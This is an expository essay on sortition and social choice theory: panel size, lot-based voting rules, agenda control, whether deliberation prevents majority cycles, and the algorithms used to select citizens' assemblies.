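A random ballot, which is a panel of one, can nearly double the average number of people disappointed. If one person in a group of 1,000 disagrees with the rest, a full vote disappoints one person. A random ballot has a one-in-1,000 chance of disappointing 999 people and otherwise disappoints one, so on average it disappoints almost two.

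For a panel of three, the worst case is a minority of about 22.6 per cent. In a population of 1,000, the panel sides with these 226 people about 13 per cent of the time. On average it disappoints about 297 people, which is 32 per cent more than the 226 disappointed by a full vote. For larger panels, halving the worst-case excess takes about four times as many members. A large panel does worst when the population is almost evenly divided. It then often picks the less popular side, but this disappoints only slightly more people than a full vote would.

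Meir and colleagues find that if consulting each member has a fixed cost, the best panel size grows as the population to the power of 2/3, so a population 1,000 times as large needs a panel only about 100 times as large. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) points out that most recent research on sortition takes the number of members as given and studies how to make the panel representative.

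### Drawing voters and then applying an ordinary rule

A panel can use rules other than majority voting. *Lot-based Voting Rules* (Walsh and Xia, 2012) studies procedures in which an official draws k voters at random and then applies a standard voting rule to their ballots. Its model is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Every two years the Task Force draws ten people from about 100 volunteers to nominate its chair. If k is 1 and the rule picks the favourite on a single ballot, the procedure is a random ballot. If k is the number of voters, the result is the same as applying the rule to the whole electorate.

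If the underlying rule treats voters alike, treats candidates alike, elects a unanimous favourite and never penalises a candidate for gaining support, the whole procedure, including the draw, does too. But it may fail to elect the electorate's Condorcet winner, even if the underlying rule always elects one when everyone votes. Suppose three of five voters rank a, b, c and the other two rank c, b, a, so that a is the Condorcet winner. If the official draws two voters, there is a one-in-ten chance that both come from the minority, and then c wins.

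Walsh and Xia also show that if the procedure has a property at every panel size, the underlying rule must have it too, since the panel can be the whole electorate. Choosing the panel by lot therefore cannot fix a faulty rule at every size, though it may at a particular size, as it does when k is 1.

By Gibbard's theorem, if a procedure meets the Pareto condition and counts the ballots of more than one randomly drawn voter, someone has a reason to manipulate the result by lying about their preferences.

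In the running example, suppose an official draws three of the five voters and applies plurality voting, with ties broken in favour of b. The fifth voter, who ranks c, a, b, must submit a ballot before the draw. In four of the ten possible panels, this voter sits with one supporter of a and one of b. An honest ballot then produces a three-way tie, which b wins. If the voter ranks a first instead, a wins. The other six panels choose the same winner either way, so lying moves a 4/10 chance from the voter's worst alternative to the second best.

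Walsh and Xia looked for protection against such lies in the difficulty of computing them. A voter who has to commit to a ballot before the draw must work out its effect on the result across all the possible panels, of which there can be a vast number. Under the ordinary Borda count, one voter who knows the other ballots can easily compute the best lie. Adding a draw makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. They proved that manipulation is also NP-hard when the draw is followed by any of several other rules, including the one that eliminates the weakest candidate round by round.

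This protection is weaker than it sounds. The proofs allow any number of candidates, but most elections have only a few. When the number of candidates and the number of people who want to lie are both limited, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of voters under any rule that treats voters alike. The method is hardly practical, since with five candidates its running time grows as the 120th power of the number of voters. But a voter does not need the exact probabilities and could estimate them by simulating a few thousand draws on a computer. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst cases, and Walsh and Xia acknowledge that hard cases may be rare. If the draw is followed by plurality voting, there is no difficulty, because the best way to help a candidate is to vote for that candidate.

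More importantly for sortition, the members of a citizens' assembly vote after the draw. They know who else is on the panel and, after some discussion, often know roughly what the others want. In the example, the fifth voter would have to consider only the panel in the room instead of all ten possible panels. An earlier paper, Walsh and Xia's *Venetian Elections and Lot-based Voting Rules*, distinguishes people who must fix their ballots before the draw from people who can adapt them after it. It describes an artificial voting rule under which the best lie is NP-hard to find before the draw and easy to find afterwards. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the relevant result for a panel that votes after the draw, as it is for any committee.

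The paper takes its title from the election of the Doge, the head of the Venetian Republic. From 1268 to 1797, the Venetians chose the Doge in ten rounds, five of them draws and five of them votes. Historians disagree about whether this procedure really prevented corruption or mainly gave the appearance of doing so. The Venetians began by drawing 30 members of the Great Council and reducing these by lot to nine. The nine elected 40 others, another draw reduced the 40 to 12, and so on. Despite the repeated draws, the last step was a vote, in which 41 electors chose the Doge.

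Drawing lots also gives the organisers new ways to influence the result. Walsh and Xia mention that a chair might tamper with the draw, choose how many voters to draw, or choose the rule that the drawn voters use. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes a method that lets anyone check its draw, which guards against tampering but not against the other two. For example, a chair who opposes a proposal with 60 per cent support can raise the chance of defeating it from 2 per cent to 35 per cent by drawing a panel of three instead of 101.

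### Panels that face only two alternatives

Defenders of sortition can reply that Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives. With two, majority voting in a panel with an odd number of members meets all of Arrow's conditions, and a cycle is impossible. A criminal jury decides between guilty and not guilty, and a citizens' panel could likewise answer only yes-or-no questions. Sprumont suggests that organisers prefer such questions because people may find it hard to rank a longer list, and because a simple question suits a popular vote.

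The reply is correct but incomplete, because somebody has to choose the two alternatives. In the population split three ways, an organiser who wants a can ask the panel to choose between a and b. One who wants b can offer b and c, and one who wants c can offer c and a. In each case, two thirds of the population prefers the organiser's favourite to the other option.

A larger panel makes this power more valuable. The organiser's favourite wins with probability 2/3 under a random ballot, 20/27 with a panel of three, and over 0.99 with a panel of 101. The organiser would decide the result even if the members were all honest and perfectly representative.

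The organiser has this power even without a cycle. In the population where 60 per cent of people rank a, b, c, the majority's favourite is a. If the panel may choose only between b and c, b has 80 per cent support, and a panel of 101 is almost certain to choose it. In Arrow's example of federal aid to education, a panel asked only whether to aid all schools or none could not choose to aid public schools alone.

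Letting the panel answer several yes-or-no questions does not solve the problem if the questions are connected. Meir and colleagues prove their guarantees for separate issues, where a person's view on one does not depend on the others and every combination of answers is acceptable. A panel could be asked three yes-or-no questions: whether it prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If it says yes to all three, it has not chosen any of the options. The more accurately the panel reflects the population split three ways, the more likely it is to give those answers.

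So the reply works best when the two alternatives are fixed in advance by something other than the organiser's wishes. A verdict on a given charge nearly meets this condition, although the prosecutor chose the charge. The reply works badly for most policy questions, where choosing which two proposals to compare is a large part of the decision.

A second panel could choose the two alternatives, but it would have to select them from the full list, so Arrow's theorem would apply to it instead. An official could also draw the two by lot, as in Gibbard's method. This takes the power to choose them away from the organiser, but the pair may not include the best-supported alternative.

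The Venetians used chance in a similar way when the 41 electors chose the Doge. Each elector nominated a candidate, and the electors considered the nominees one at a time in random order. The first to receive 25 votes became Doge, so if two nominees each had enough support, the one drawn first won. Later, the Venetians began voting on all the nominees at once.

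## Whether deliberation removes majority cycles

Members of a citizens' assembly deliberate for days or weeks before they vote, and some theorists of democracy expect this to prevent the combinations of rankings that produce majority cycles. If they are right, a panel could use majority voting and give up only Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain.

### Options along a line

Suppose the five voters of the running example are choosing how to generate electricity, an illustration List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) use in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. Option a is coal, b is natural gas and c is wind. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and gas lies in between. Two voters rank the options coal, gas, wind; two rank them gas, wind, coal; and one ranks them wind, coal, gas.

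The first four voters have single-peaked preferences on the line from coal through gas to wind. Each has a favourite, and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The fifth voter's preferences are not single-peaked on this line, because this voter likes wind best but ranks coal above gas, which is closer to wind. No other order of the options would make all five voters' preferences single-peaked, because the middle option is never the last choice of someone with single-peaked preferences, and here each option is somebody's last choice.

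If the fifth voter changes their ranking to wind, gas, coal, the cycle disappears. Gas now beats coal by 3 to 2 and wind by 4 to 1, and wind beats coal by 3 to 2, so the group ranks gas first, wind second and coal third. If the voters line up by favourite in the order coal, coal, gas, gas, wind, the middle voter prefers gas.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this works for any number of options, provided the number of voters is odd. The median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further left prefer the median voter's favourite to any option on its right, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to options on the left, so the median favourite is a Condorcet winner. The majority's ranking of the remaining options is also transitive. If the group adopts the median favourite, no one can gain by lying. A voter on the left can move the median only by claiming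 to be on the right, which makes the result worse for them.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Unanimity would also prevent cycles, but discussion rarely produces it. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argue that discussion can create the conditions for coherent majority decisions without it. People who have to justify their preferences must give reasons that others can recognise, and this tends to reveal what is at stake. List calls the result meta-agreement, in which people agree on how to describe the problem but still disagree about the answer.

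List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, divides the process into three steps. The group first settles on an issue dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment. It then agrees where each option lies on it. Finally, each member picks a favourite position and ranks the other options by their distance from it. People who care most about cost will still choose coal and environmentalists wind, but both will put gas second.

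William Riker, who thought Arrow's theorem made the will of the people incoherent, accepted part of this argument. He wrote that a transitive result would follow if discussion and civic education gave voters a common view of the political dimension, but he expected this to happen only on "issues of minor importance".

### Evidence from deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a co-author of List and Luskin, developed the deliberative poll, which can be used to test the argument. The organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, and they question panels of experts with competing views. They then answer the original questions again.

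List and colleagues used nine such polls, each with 132 to 343 participants, in which people had ranked three to five options on a total of 13 issues. Six polls concerned electricity supply in Texas. The others dealt with the British monarchy, Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut: the future of the airport and the sharing of property taxes between towns.

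Large groups almost never have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so the study measured how close they came. It found the ordering of the options along a line that made the most participants' rankings single-peaked, then calculated the share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on it. If nobody is indifferent between options, this share cannot fall below 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four or 2/15 with five.

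The measure rose by 0.10 on average. The table groups the issues by salience, or how much public attention they had already received. The last two columns divide participants by their scores on a factual quiz after the discussion. These columns leave out three of the Texas polls, which had too few quiz questions.

| Salience | Issues | Before | After | Change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
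|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on tax sharing in New Haven. Few people had thought about this issue before, and its four options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The high-salience issues all had three options and so started from a higher minimum, but the pattern remained when List and colleagues adjusted for this.

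The fall among less informed participants on high-salience issues is partly a result of how the measure works. It counts only people who fit the most popular line. In the Australian and airport polls, a different line became the most popular among these participants during the weekend. Many still fitted the old line, so fewer fitted the new line than had fitted the old one before.

Growing consensus does not explain the gains, because agreement on a favourite option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. The gains also do not seem to come from reading the briefing materials at home. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, and each half made most or all of its gain on taxes while discussing taxes.

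An important limitation of the study is that all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before the discussion as well as after it, so there was no cycle for the discussion to remove. The case for deliberation therefore rests on the link between the measure and the risk of a cycle. List and colleagues found that in simulated groups of 101 voters with three options, a Condorcet winner became more likely as the measure rose.

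This link is only statistical. The five voters of the running example score 4/5, about the same as New Haven after its discussion of taxes, and they have a cycle. If 101 voters split 50, 50 and 1 among the same three rankings, they score 100/101 and still have a cycle, because the single voter breaks two 50–50 ties. Such exact balance is unlikely in practice, but a high score does not guarantee a consistent result the way Black's theorem does.

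Discussion had a more visible effect on which option won. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. Australian participants favoured a directly elected president at first and one appointed by parliament by the end. Among people who had been interviewed but did not attend, the directly elected president remained the winner.

### What a shared dimension requires

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that the three steps would lead to single-peaked preferences. They object that the steps require more agreement than their defenders suppose, and perhaps more than agreeing on the answer itself would require.

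If everyone in a group agreed that only productivity mattered, and agreed how productive each option was, they would all rank the options the same way. To disagree along a single line, they need two opposed values, such as productivity and fairness. They must also believe that more of one always means less of the other, and agree on what each value means and what effects each policy would have. In many political disputes, people share a goal but disagree about these effects.

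People can sometimes agree on an answer more easily because they can reach it for different reasons. Ottonelli and Porello point out that several kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality but meant different things by it. They also worry that once a group thinks it has agreed on a dimension, a dissenter whose ranking does not fit can seem irrational, though that person may have understood the dimension differently.

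This objection weakens the explanation more than the measurements. People's rankings can be single-peaked even if they don't share an understanding of the problem. List and colleagues note that participants might just copy the rankings of politicians they trust. They think learning played a part, because the measure rose more among people who finished the weekend well informed. That is reasonable evidence against pure copying, but a factual quiz cannot show that people framed the issue in the same way.

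A related difficulty is that many issues have more than one dimension. Suppose someone in the electricity debate points out that the region would have to import its gas from an unreliable supplier. A voter who cares about clean air but fears shortages could now sensibly rank wind first, coal second and gas last. This is the fifth voter's original ranking, which creates the cycle, so the discussion has made a consistent majority decision harder even though it has improved everyone's understanding of the problem.

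List replies that weaker conditions than single-peakedness also prevent cycles. Amartya Sen showed that it is enough if every set of three options contains one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks last. This condition does not require the options to lie along a single line, so groups can meet it on issues with several dimensions. But, as List acknowledges, it is harder to see why discussion would produce such a pattern, whereas the argument from shared dimensions at least offers a mechanism for single-peakedness.

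### A model in which discussion creates cycles

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) used a computer to simulate discussion. The simulated discussion usually made the group's preferences more orderly, but it tended to create cycles when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

In the model, participants take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, each listener may move to a compromise between their own ranking and the announced one. This compromise minimises a weighted sum of its squared distances from the two rankings. More biased listeners put more weight on staying close to their own.

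One way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of options that they order differently. Suppose a listener starts with the ranking a, b, c and then chooses the ranking that minimises a weighted sum of squared distances, with a weight of 0.8 on the distance from her original ranking and 0.2 on the distance from the speaker's. If the speaker announces the reverse, c, b, a, the distance between their rankings is 3. Keeping her ranking gives a sum of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while swapping two neighbouring options gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so she makes one swap. If the speaker announces b, c, a, the distance is 2. Keeping her ranking gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, while swapping a and b gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, so she keeps her ranking.

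At this level of bias, people change their rankings only in response to someone with the exact opposite ranking, so the discussion stops once no two members have opposite rankings. The rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b meet this condition, since none is the reverse of another. A group can therefore end up with only the three rankings that make up a majority cycle, after losing the other three that might have balanced them.

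Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated the result with 51 voters and three options. When the weight on one's own opinion was below 0.73, no cycles remained after discussion. Between about 0.73 and 0.85, some groups that had started without a cycle ended with one, but only when the distance between two rankings was measured by the number of pairs of options they ordered differently. Under two other measures, all six rankings survived in that range.

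So the result depends on a narrow range of bias and on a technical choice with no obvious counterpart in a real meeting. The participants also exchange rankings without giving reasons, and they begin with rankings drawn at random, which already makes cycles fairly likely. The model still shows that willingness to compromise does not guarantee coherence. It also raises doubts about where the coherence comes from when discussion does produce it. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, reports later simulations in which the first speaker had far more influence than others. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was closest to the final majority ranking, or tied for closest, in over a third of runs, compared with about 8 per cent for an ordinary participant. Preferences also became more orderly in the runs where early speakers had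 more influence.

### Riker's suspicion and Mackie's reply

Riker's main concern was agenda control. In a cycle, the result reveals more about the person who set the order of voting than about the voters. He added that observers can rarely tell when this has happened, because legislatures seldom vote on every pair of options. In 1956 the US House of Representatives amended a bill on federal aid for school building to exclude segregated schools, and then rejected the amended bill. Riker believed the House would have preferred the original bill to no bill, which would complete a cycle, but it never voted on that choice.

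In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2006) observes that most democratic theorists answered this challenge indirectly. Some argued that cycles are good for democracy, and others that deliberation would reduce them. Mackie himself argues that cycles hardly ever occur. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), he re-examined the published examples, including the school bill, and concluded that nearly all were mistaken.

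This reply is convincing about cycles, and the 13 deliberative polls support it. But it also weakens the case for deliberation as a remedy, because if cycles are rare, deliberation has few to remove. It also doesn't settle whether agenda control is possible in a particular assembly, since answering that requires looking at the ballots.

### How two assemblies voted

In 2004 an assembly of 160 randomly drawn citizens in British Columbia considered whether the province should change its electoral system. Under the existing system, first past the post, each district fills one seat by plurality voting. By October the members had narrowed the alternatives to the single transferable vote (STV), in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats, and mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), which combines local districts with party lists.

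An assembly of 99 Irish citizens voted in April 2017 on the article of the constitution that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. Members could vote to keep the article, delete it, or replace it. A replacement could authorise parliament to legislate on abortion or set out the rules in the constitution itself.

| Assembly | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | STV or MMP? | STV, by 123 to 31 |
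| British Columbia | Keep the existing system? | No, by 142 to 11 |
| British Columbia | Recommend STV in a referendum? | Yes, by 146 to 7 |
| Ireland | Keep the article in full? | No, by 87 to 13 per cent |
| Ireland | Delete it or replace it? | Replace, by 56 to 44 per cent |
| Ireland | Let parliament legislate, or put rules in the constitution? | Parliament, by 57 to 43 per cent |

The order of the ballots almost certainly made no difference in British Columbia. Of the 123 members who preferred STV to MMP, at most 11 wanted to keep the existing system. If members' views did not change between ballots, STV was the favourite of at least 112 of the 154 who voted, enough to win in any order and under almost any rule. The members avoided a cycle even though they judged the systems by several values, including proportional results, local representation and choice for voters, rather than on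 a single shared dimension. The order or framing could have mattered only earlier, when the assembly reduced the many possible systems to two.

The Irish ballots are harder to interpret because the members never voted directly between deletion and the winning option, which was to let parliament legislate. In the second ballot, they chose between deletion and replacement before they knew what the replacement would be.

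Suppose the four options formed a line in the order keep, constitutional rules, parliament, delete, and everyone had single-peaked preferences and voted for whichever side contained their favourite. The results then imply that 13 per cent of members most wanted to keep the article, 30 per cent wanted constitutional rules, 13 per cent wanted parliament to decide and 44 per cent wanted deletion. The median member wanted parliament to decide, so this option would have beaten each of the others head to head, whatever the order of the pairwise votes. But deletion would have won if each member had simply voted for their favourite of the four options.

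The totals are also consistent with a cycle. Constitutional rules could be liberal or restrictive, so they had no fixed place on the line. Some members might have wanted the constitution to guarantee access to abortion and, failing that, preferred deletion to a clause that expressly let parliament restrict it. Suppose that a third of those who favoured constitutional rules, or 10 per cent of the assembly, had this ranking, and that those who favoured parliament put constitutional rules second. Deletion would then beat parliament by 54 to 46, parliament would beat constitutional rules by 57 to 43, and constitutional rules would beat deletion by 56 to 44.

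In that case, the order of the votes decided the result. If the assembly had first chosen the best replacement and then compared it with deletion, it would have recommended deletion. There is no evidence that members held these views, and it is at least as plausible that their preferences fit the single line. A ballot on which members ranked all four options would have shown which was true, and whether the option that Ireland later put to a referendum was the assembly's real preference or a product of the voting order.

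Organisers can also influence an assembly before it votes. *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation*, a blog post, quotes Eoin O'Malley, who took part in Ireland's earlier constitutional convention, on how much the choice of experts mattered. All the experts on the electoral system favoured keeping it, and O'Malley thought that its flaws received too little debate as a result, though nobody had intended this. A group that hears the case for only one option may well end up with orderly preferences and a clear Condorcet winner, so the absence of a cycle is little evidence that the discussion was fair.

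## How a panel is drawn and whom it represents

Arrow's theorem applies within a panel chosen by lot as it does in any electorate, so sortition cannot be justified as a way to escape it. Defenders of sortition usually argue that everyone should have an equal chance of a seat and that the panel should resemble the public. A lottery would come close to meeting both goals if everyone picked agreed to serve, but most people decline, so organisers have to compromise on one goal to meet the other.

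### The ideal lottery

Suppose an official draws k people from a complete list of a large population, with equal chances for all, and everyone drawn takes part. A group that makes up a share p of the population will have a share p of the panel on average. In a single draw, its share typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/k), the standard error. For a group with 30 per cent of the population and a panel of 100, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. In about 95 per cent of draws, the group gets between 21 and 39 of the 100 seats.

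Halving a panel's sampling error takes four times as many members. The size of the population hardly matters, so a town needs almost as large a panel as a country does.

Most real panels have fewer than 100 members. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median panel in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has 40 members, and that only six panels have more than 800. With 40 members, the standard error for the same group is 7.2 points. If 60 per cent of the public favours a policy, support among the 40 before any discussion will usually be between 45 and 75 per cent. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed such bodies in 1970, later suggested about 1,000 members, which would narrow the range to between 57 and 63 per cent.

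Small groups may be missing altogether. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population is absent from 45 per cent of 40-person panels.

### From invitations to volunteers

Organisers first need a list of people to invite. Electoral registers often leave out immigrants, homeless people and people who don't vote. In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so giving every resident an equal chance of an invitation takes planning. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes an assembly on nutrition whose organisers wanted to do this while sending 20,000 letters to residents of at most 80 municipalities.

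A typical mailing elsewhere goes to 10,000 people, according to Brett Hennig, a founder of the Sortition Foundation, which is a British non-profit that recruits assemblies. He adds in *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023) that organisers in the United Kingdom send extra letters to poorer areas, where fewer people reply.

The next step is to collect the people who say yes into a pool of volunteers. Spada and Peixoto give these acceptance rates, mostly from the OECD database:

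| Assembly | Share of those invited who joined the pool |
|---|---|
| Median of 343 panels | 4% |
| Belgium | 3% |
| Ireland, two assemblies | 7.5% and 10% |
| Bologna, Italy | 17.5% |
| United Kingdom, on Brexit, 2017 | 23% |
| Georgia | 44% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because organisers count acceptance in different ways. For the Brexit assembly, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to join the pool. Counting everyone who was interested would have given a rate of 55 per cent instead of 23.

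Few of the people invited accept, and those with more education volunteer far more often, so the volunteers are not typical of the population. Organisers therefore set quotas, usually for age, gender, region and education, and sometimes for ethnicity, disability or opinions. A quota might require a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women. Organisers then hold a second lottery among the volunteers to pick a panel that meets all the quotas.

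### Quotas against equal chances

Giving every volunteer an equal chance can conflict with making the panel match the population. In a made-up example, organisers invite 5,000 people with degrees and 5,000 without, in a population evenly divided between the two groups. Six per cent of the graduates and 2 per cent of the others volunteer, so the pool contains 300 graduates and 100 people without degrees. If the organisers draw 40 members at random from the whole pool, each volunteer has a 10 per cent chance, but about 30 members will be graduates. If they reserve 20 seats for each group, the panel matches the population, but a graduate's chance falls to 6.7 per cent and a non-graduate's rises to 20 per cent.

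The quotas give volunteers from the two groups unequal chances of selection, but they make the groups' chances of serving more equal in the wider population. With quotas, 20 of the 5,000 people invited from each group get a seat. Without them, 30 graduates would serve for every 10 people without degrees. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found the same pattern in a simulation. When volunteers had nearly equal chances of selection, people's overall chances of serving were roughly proportional to how willing they were to volunteer.

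It matters whose chances are supposed to be equal. Most work on selection considers only the volunteers, on the grounds that everyone willing to serve deserves a fair share of the opportunity. Under quotas, a volunteer's chance depends on who else volunteered. The random ballot avoids the problem of whose chances to equalize because everyone who votes has already taken part.

### How the algorithms choose

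With one quota category, organisers can hold a separate draw in each group. When several categories overlap, it can be hard to find even one panel that meets all the quotas. For example, a pool might have nine volunteers: four women with degrees, two women without, two men with degrees and one man without. Suppose a two-seat panel must include one woman and one man, and one person with a degree and one without. It must therefore pair either a woman with a degree and the man without one, or a woman without a degree and a man with one.

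Older algorithms fill the seats one at a time, picking at random among volunteers who seem unlikely to make the quotas unreachable later. This usually produces a panel that meets the quotas, but it doesn't control each volunteer's chance of selection. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested LEGACY, one such algorithm that the Sortition Foundation had used, on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection.

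The people it left out tended to have many traits that were too common in the pool. Even if such people volunteer more often, Flanigan and colleagues show that this can't make up for their low chances of being chosen later. In the median assembly, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had less than a hundredth of the average chance. That person would have to volunteer over 100 times as often as average to compensate, which is impossible when the average response rate is 2 to 5 per cent.

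Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, takes the volunteers' traits, the quotas and the size of the panel. It calculates a lottery over valid panels that makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible. Among lotteries that tie on this, it makes the second-lowest chance as high as possible, and so on. It outputs a list of panels with a probability for each, and a final draw picks one.

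In the example, LEXIMIN gives the first kind of panel a probability of 2/3. The man without a degree then has a 2/3 chance of being chosen, and each of the other eight volunteers has a 1/6 chance. Raising the probability of the first kind of panel would help the four women with degrees, but it would push the two women without degrees and the two men with degrees below 1/6.

Real pools allow too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over them, and searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. It repeats this until no panel would help. In one assembly, 312 people volunteered for 35 seats, so their average chance of selection was 11.2 per cent. The lowest chance any volunteer had was 6.7 per cent under LEXIMIN and at most 0.32 per cent under LEGACY. Across the ten assemblies, LEXIMIN's lowest chance was between 26 and 65 per cent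 of the average. In the median assembly, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

Organisers can also hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they converted LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 equally likely panels, numbered 000 to 999, and chose one by drawing three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting the panels that included them. Such algorithms are now routine. Flanigan and Volić report that people used Panelot, a free website run by the algorithms' developers, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

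### Making the draw as random as possible

Giving individuals equal chances does not determine who serves together. In the example, a lottery could always pair the first woman without a degree with the first man who has one, and the second woman with the second man. Everyone's chances would be the same as before, but the first woman and the second man could never serve together. LEXIMIN often excludes pairs in this way because its final list is short.

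In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose giving every valid panel the same probability. This maximises entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a draw is. The rule is equivalent to drawing the required number of volunteers at random and redrawing until the panel meets the quotas, which is easy to explain but would take far too long to do. Their algorithm instead builds a panel person by person, using counts of how many valid panels each choice would leave open. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies. The other eight all had unusually many quota categories.

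The nine volunteers can form eight valid panels, four of each kind. If each panel is equally likely, each woman with a degree has a 1/8 chance of selection, less than LEXIMIN's minimum of 1/6. LEXIMIN also had the highest minimum in real data, averaging 8.0 per cent across 47 assemblies, compared with 3.4 per cent under maximum entropy and 2.1 per cent under LEGACY.

In return, the panels were more varied. De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one quota category at a time, such as age, and checked how often panels still met that quota by chance. In a fair number of cases LEXIMIN never could, because no panel on its list met the quota. This is a serious drawback, since every real panel has traits that its organisers did not think to balance. A hybrid method keeps each person's chance of selection under LEXIMIN and makes the draw as random as those chances allow. Its panels were nearly as varied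 as those from pure maximum entropy, but it finished within the time limit for only 48 of the 86 assemblies.

### Volunteers who misreport

Volunteers report their own traits, so they can try to improve their chances by lying. Suppose one of the two men with degrees says he has none. Under LEXIMIN, his chance doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. If he wins a seat, he serves with a woman who has a degree, and the panel appears to meet its education quota but does not.

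Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that LEXIMIN is vulnerable to lying because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest. Someone who claims a rare and badly needed combination of traits may therefore be certain of a seat. An alternative called Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible, which removes most of the reward for lying, but it ignores the lowest chances and often gives many people no chance at all.

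Their compromise, Goldilocks, minimises the sum of two ratios: the highest chance divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. The table shows the results of all four methods for the nine volunteers.

| Method | Each woman with a degree | Each woman without | Each man with a degree | The man without | A man with a degree who hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
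| Maximum entropy | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Minimax | 1/12 on average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Goldilocks | 1/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 4/9 | 1/3 |

Under Minimax the man gains nothing by lying, but the method could give one of the four women with degrees a 1/3 chance of selection and the other three no chance. Goldilocks keeps everyone's chance between half and twice the average of 2/9, and lying raises the man's chance by only 1/18. In most of the real assemblies that Baharav and Flanigan examined, Goldilocks made the lowest chance nearly as high as possible while keeping the highest chance nearly as low as possible.

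A larger pool can also reduce the gain from lying. Baharav and Flanigan prove this for Goldilocks, provided that many volunteers share each combination of traits. De Azevedo and Gölz prove a similar result for maximum entropy, which does badly in the example partly because the pool is so small. Organisers still have to rely on people's honesty about traits that are hard to check, such as political views.

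Members may also drop out after the draw and leave the quotas unmet. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) develops a selection method that accounts for dropouts while keeping every volunteer's chance of being selected between a lower and an upper limit.

### Panels that rotate

A standing assembly can also include small groups by giving them seats in turn. The German-speaking community of Belgium set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019, which works with panels whose members change. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, consider a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two others an eighth each. On a panel of four, the largest group should have two seats and the second largest should have one. The two small groups can alternate in the last seat from one panel to the next.

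The method treats any set of similar people as a group, so it needs no fixed list of groups. It assumes that one can measure how different any two people are. Each panel should include someone close to every group that is large enough to deserve a seat. The same should hold for the first two panels combined, the first three, and so on. Everyone in the population should also have the same overall chance of serving.

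Kalaycı and Micha found an algorithm that gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen and approximately meets the other two requirements, but its guarantee of how closely members resemble each group weakens exponentially as the number of panels grows. If only the combined panels have to be representative, a second algorithm gives a guarantee that does not weaken.

The model assumes that everyone drawn agrees to serve, so it does not address refusals. Taking turns suits some decisions better than others. A group that has no seat on the panel on housing gains little from a seat on the next panel if that one deals with buses.

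### What quotas cannot fix

Quotas balance only the traits that organisers choose and measure. Of the 5,000 people without degrees in the earlier example, half might trust the government and half might not. If 3 per cent of the first half and 1 per cent of the second volunteer, the pool contains 75 people who trust the government and 25 who do not. About 15 of the 20 seats reserved for people without degrees then go to those who trust the government. Inviting more people or enlarging the panel would not change this bias.

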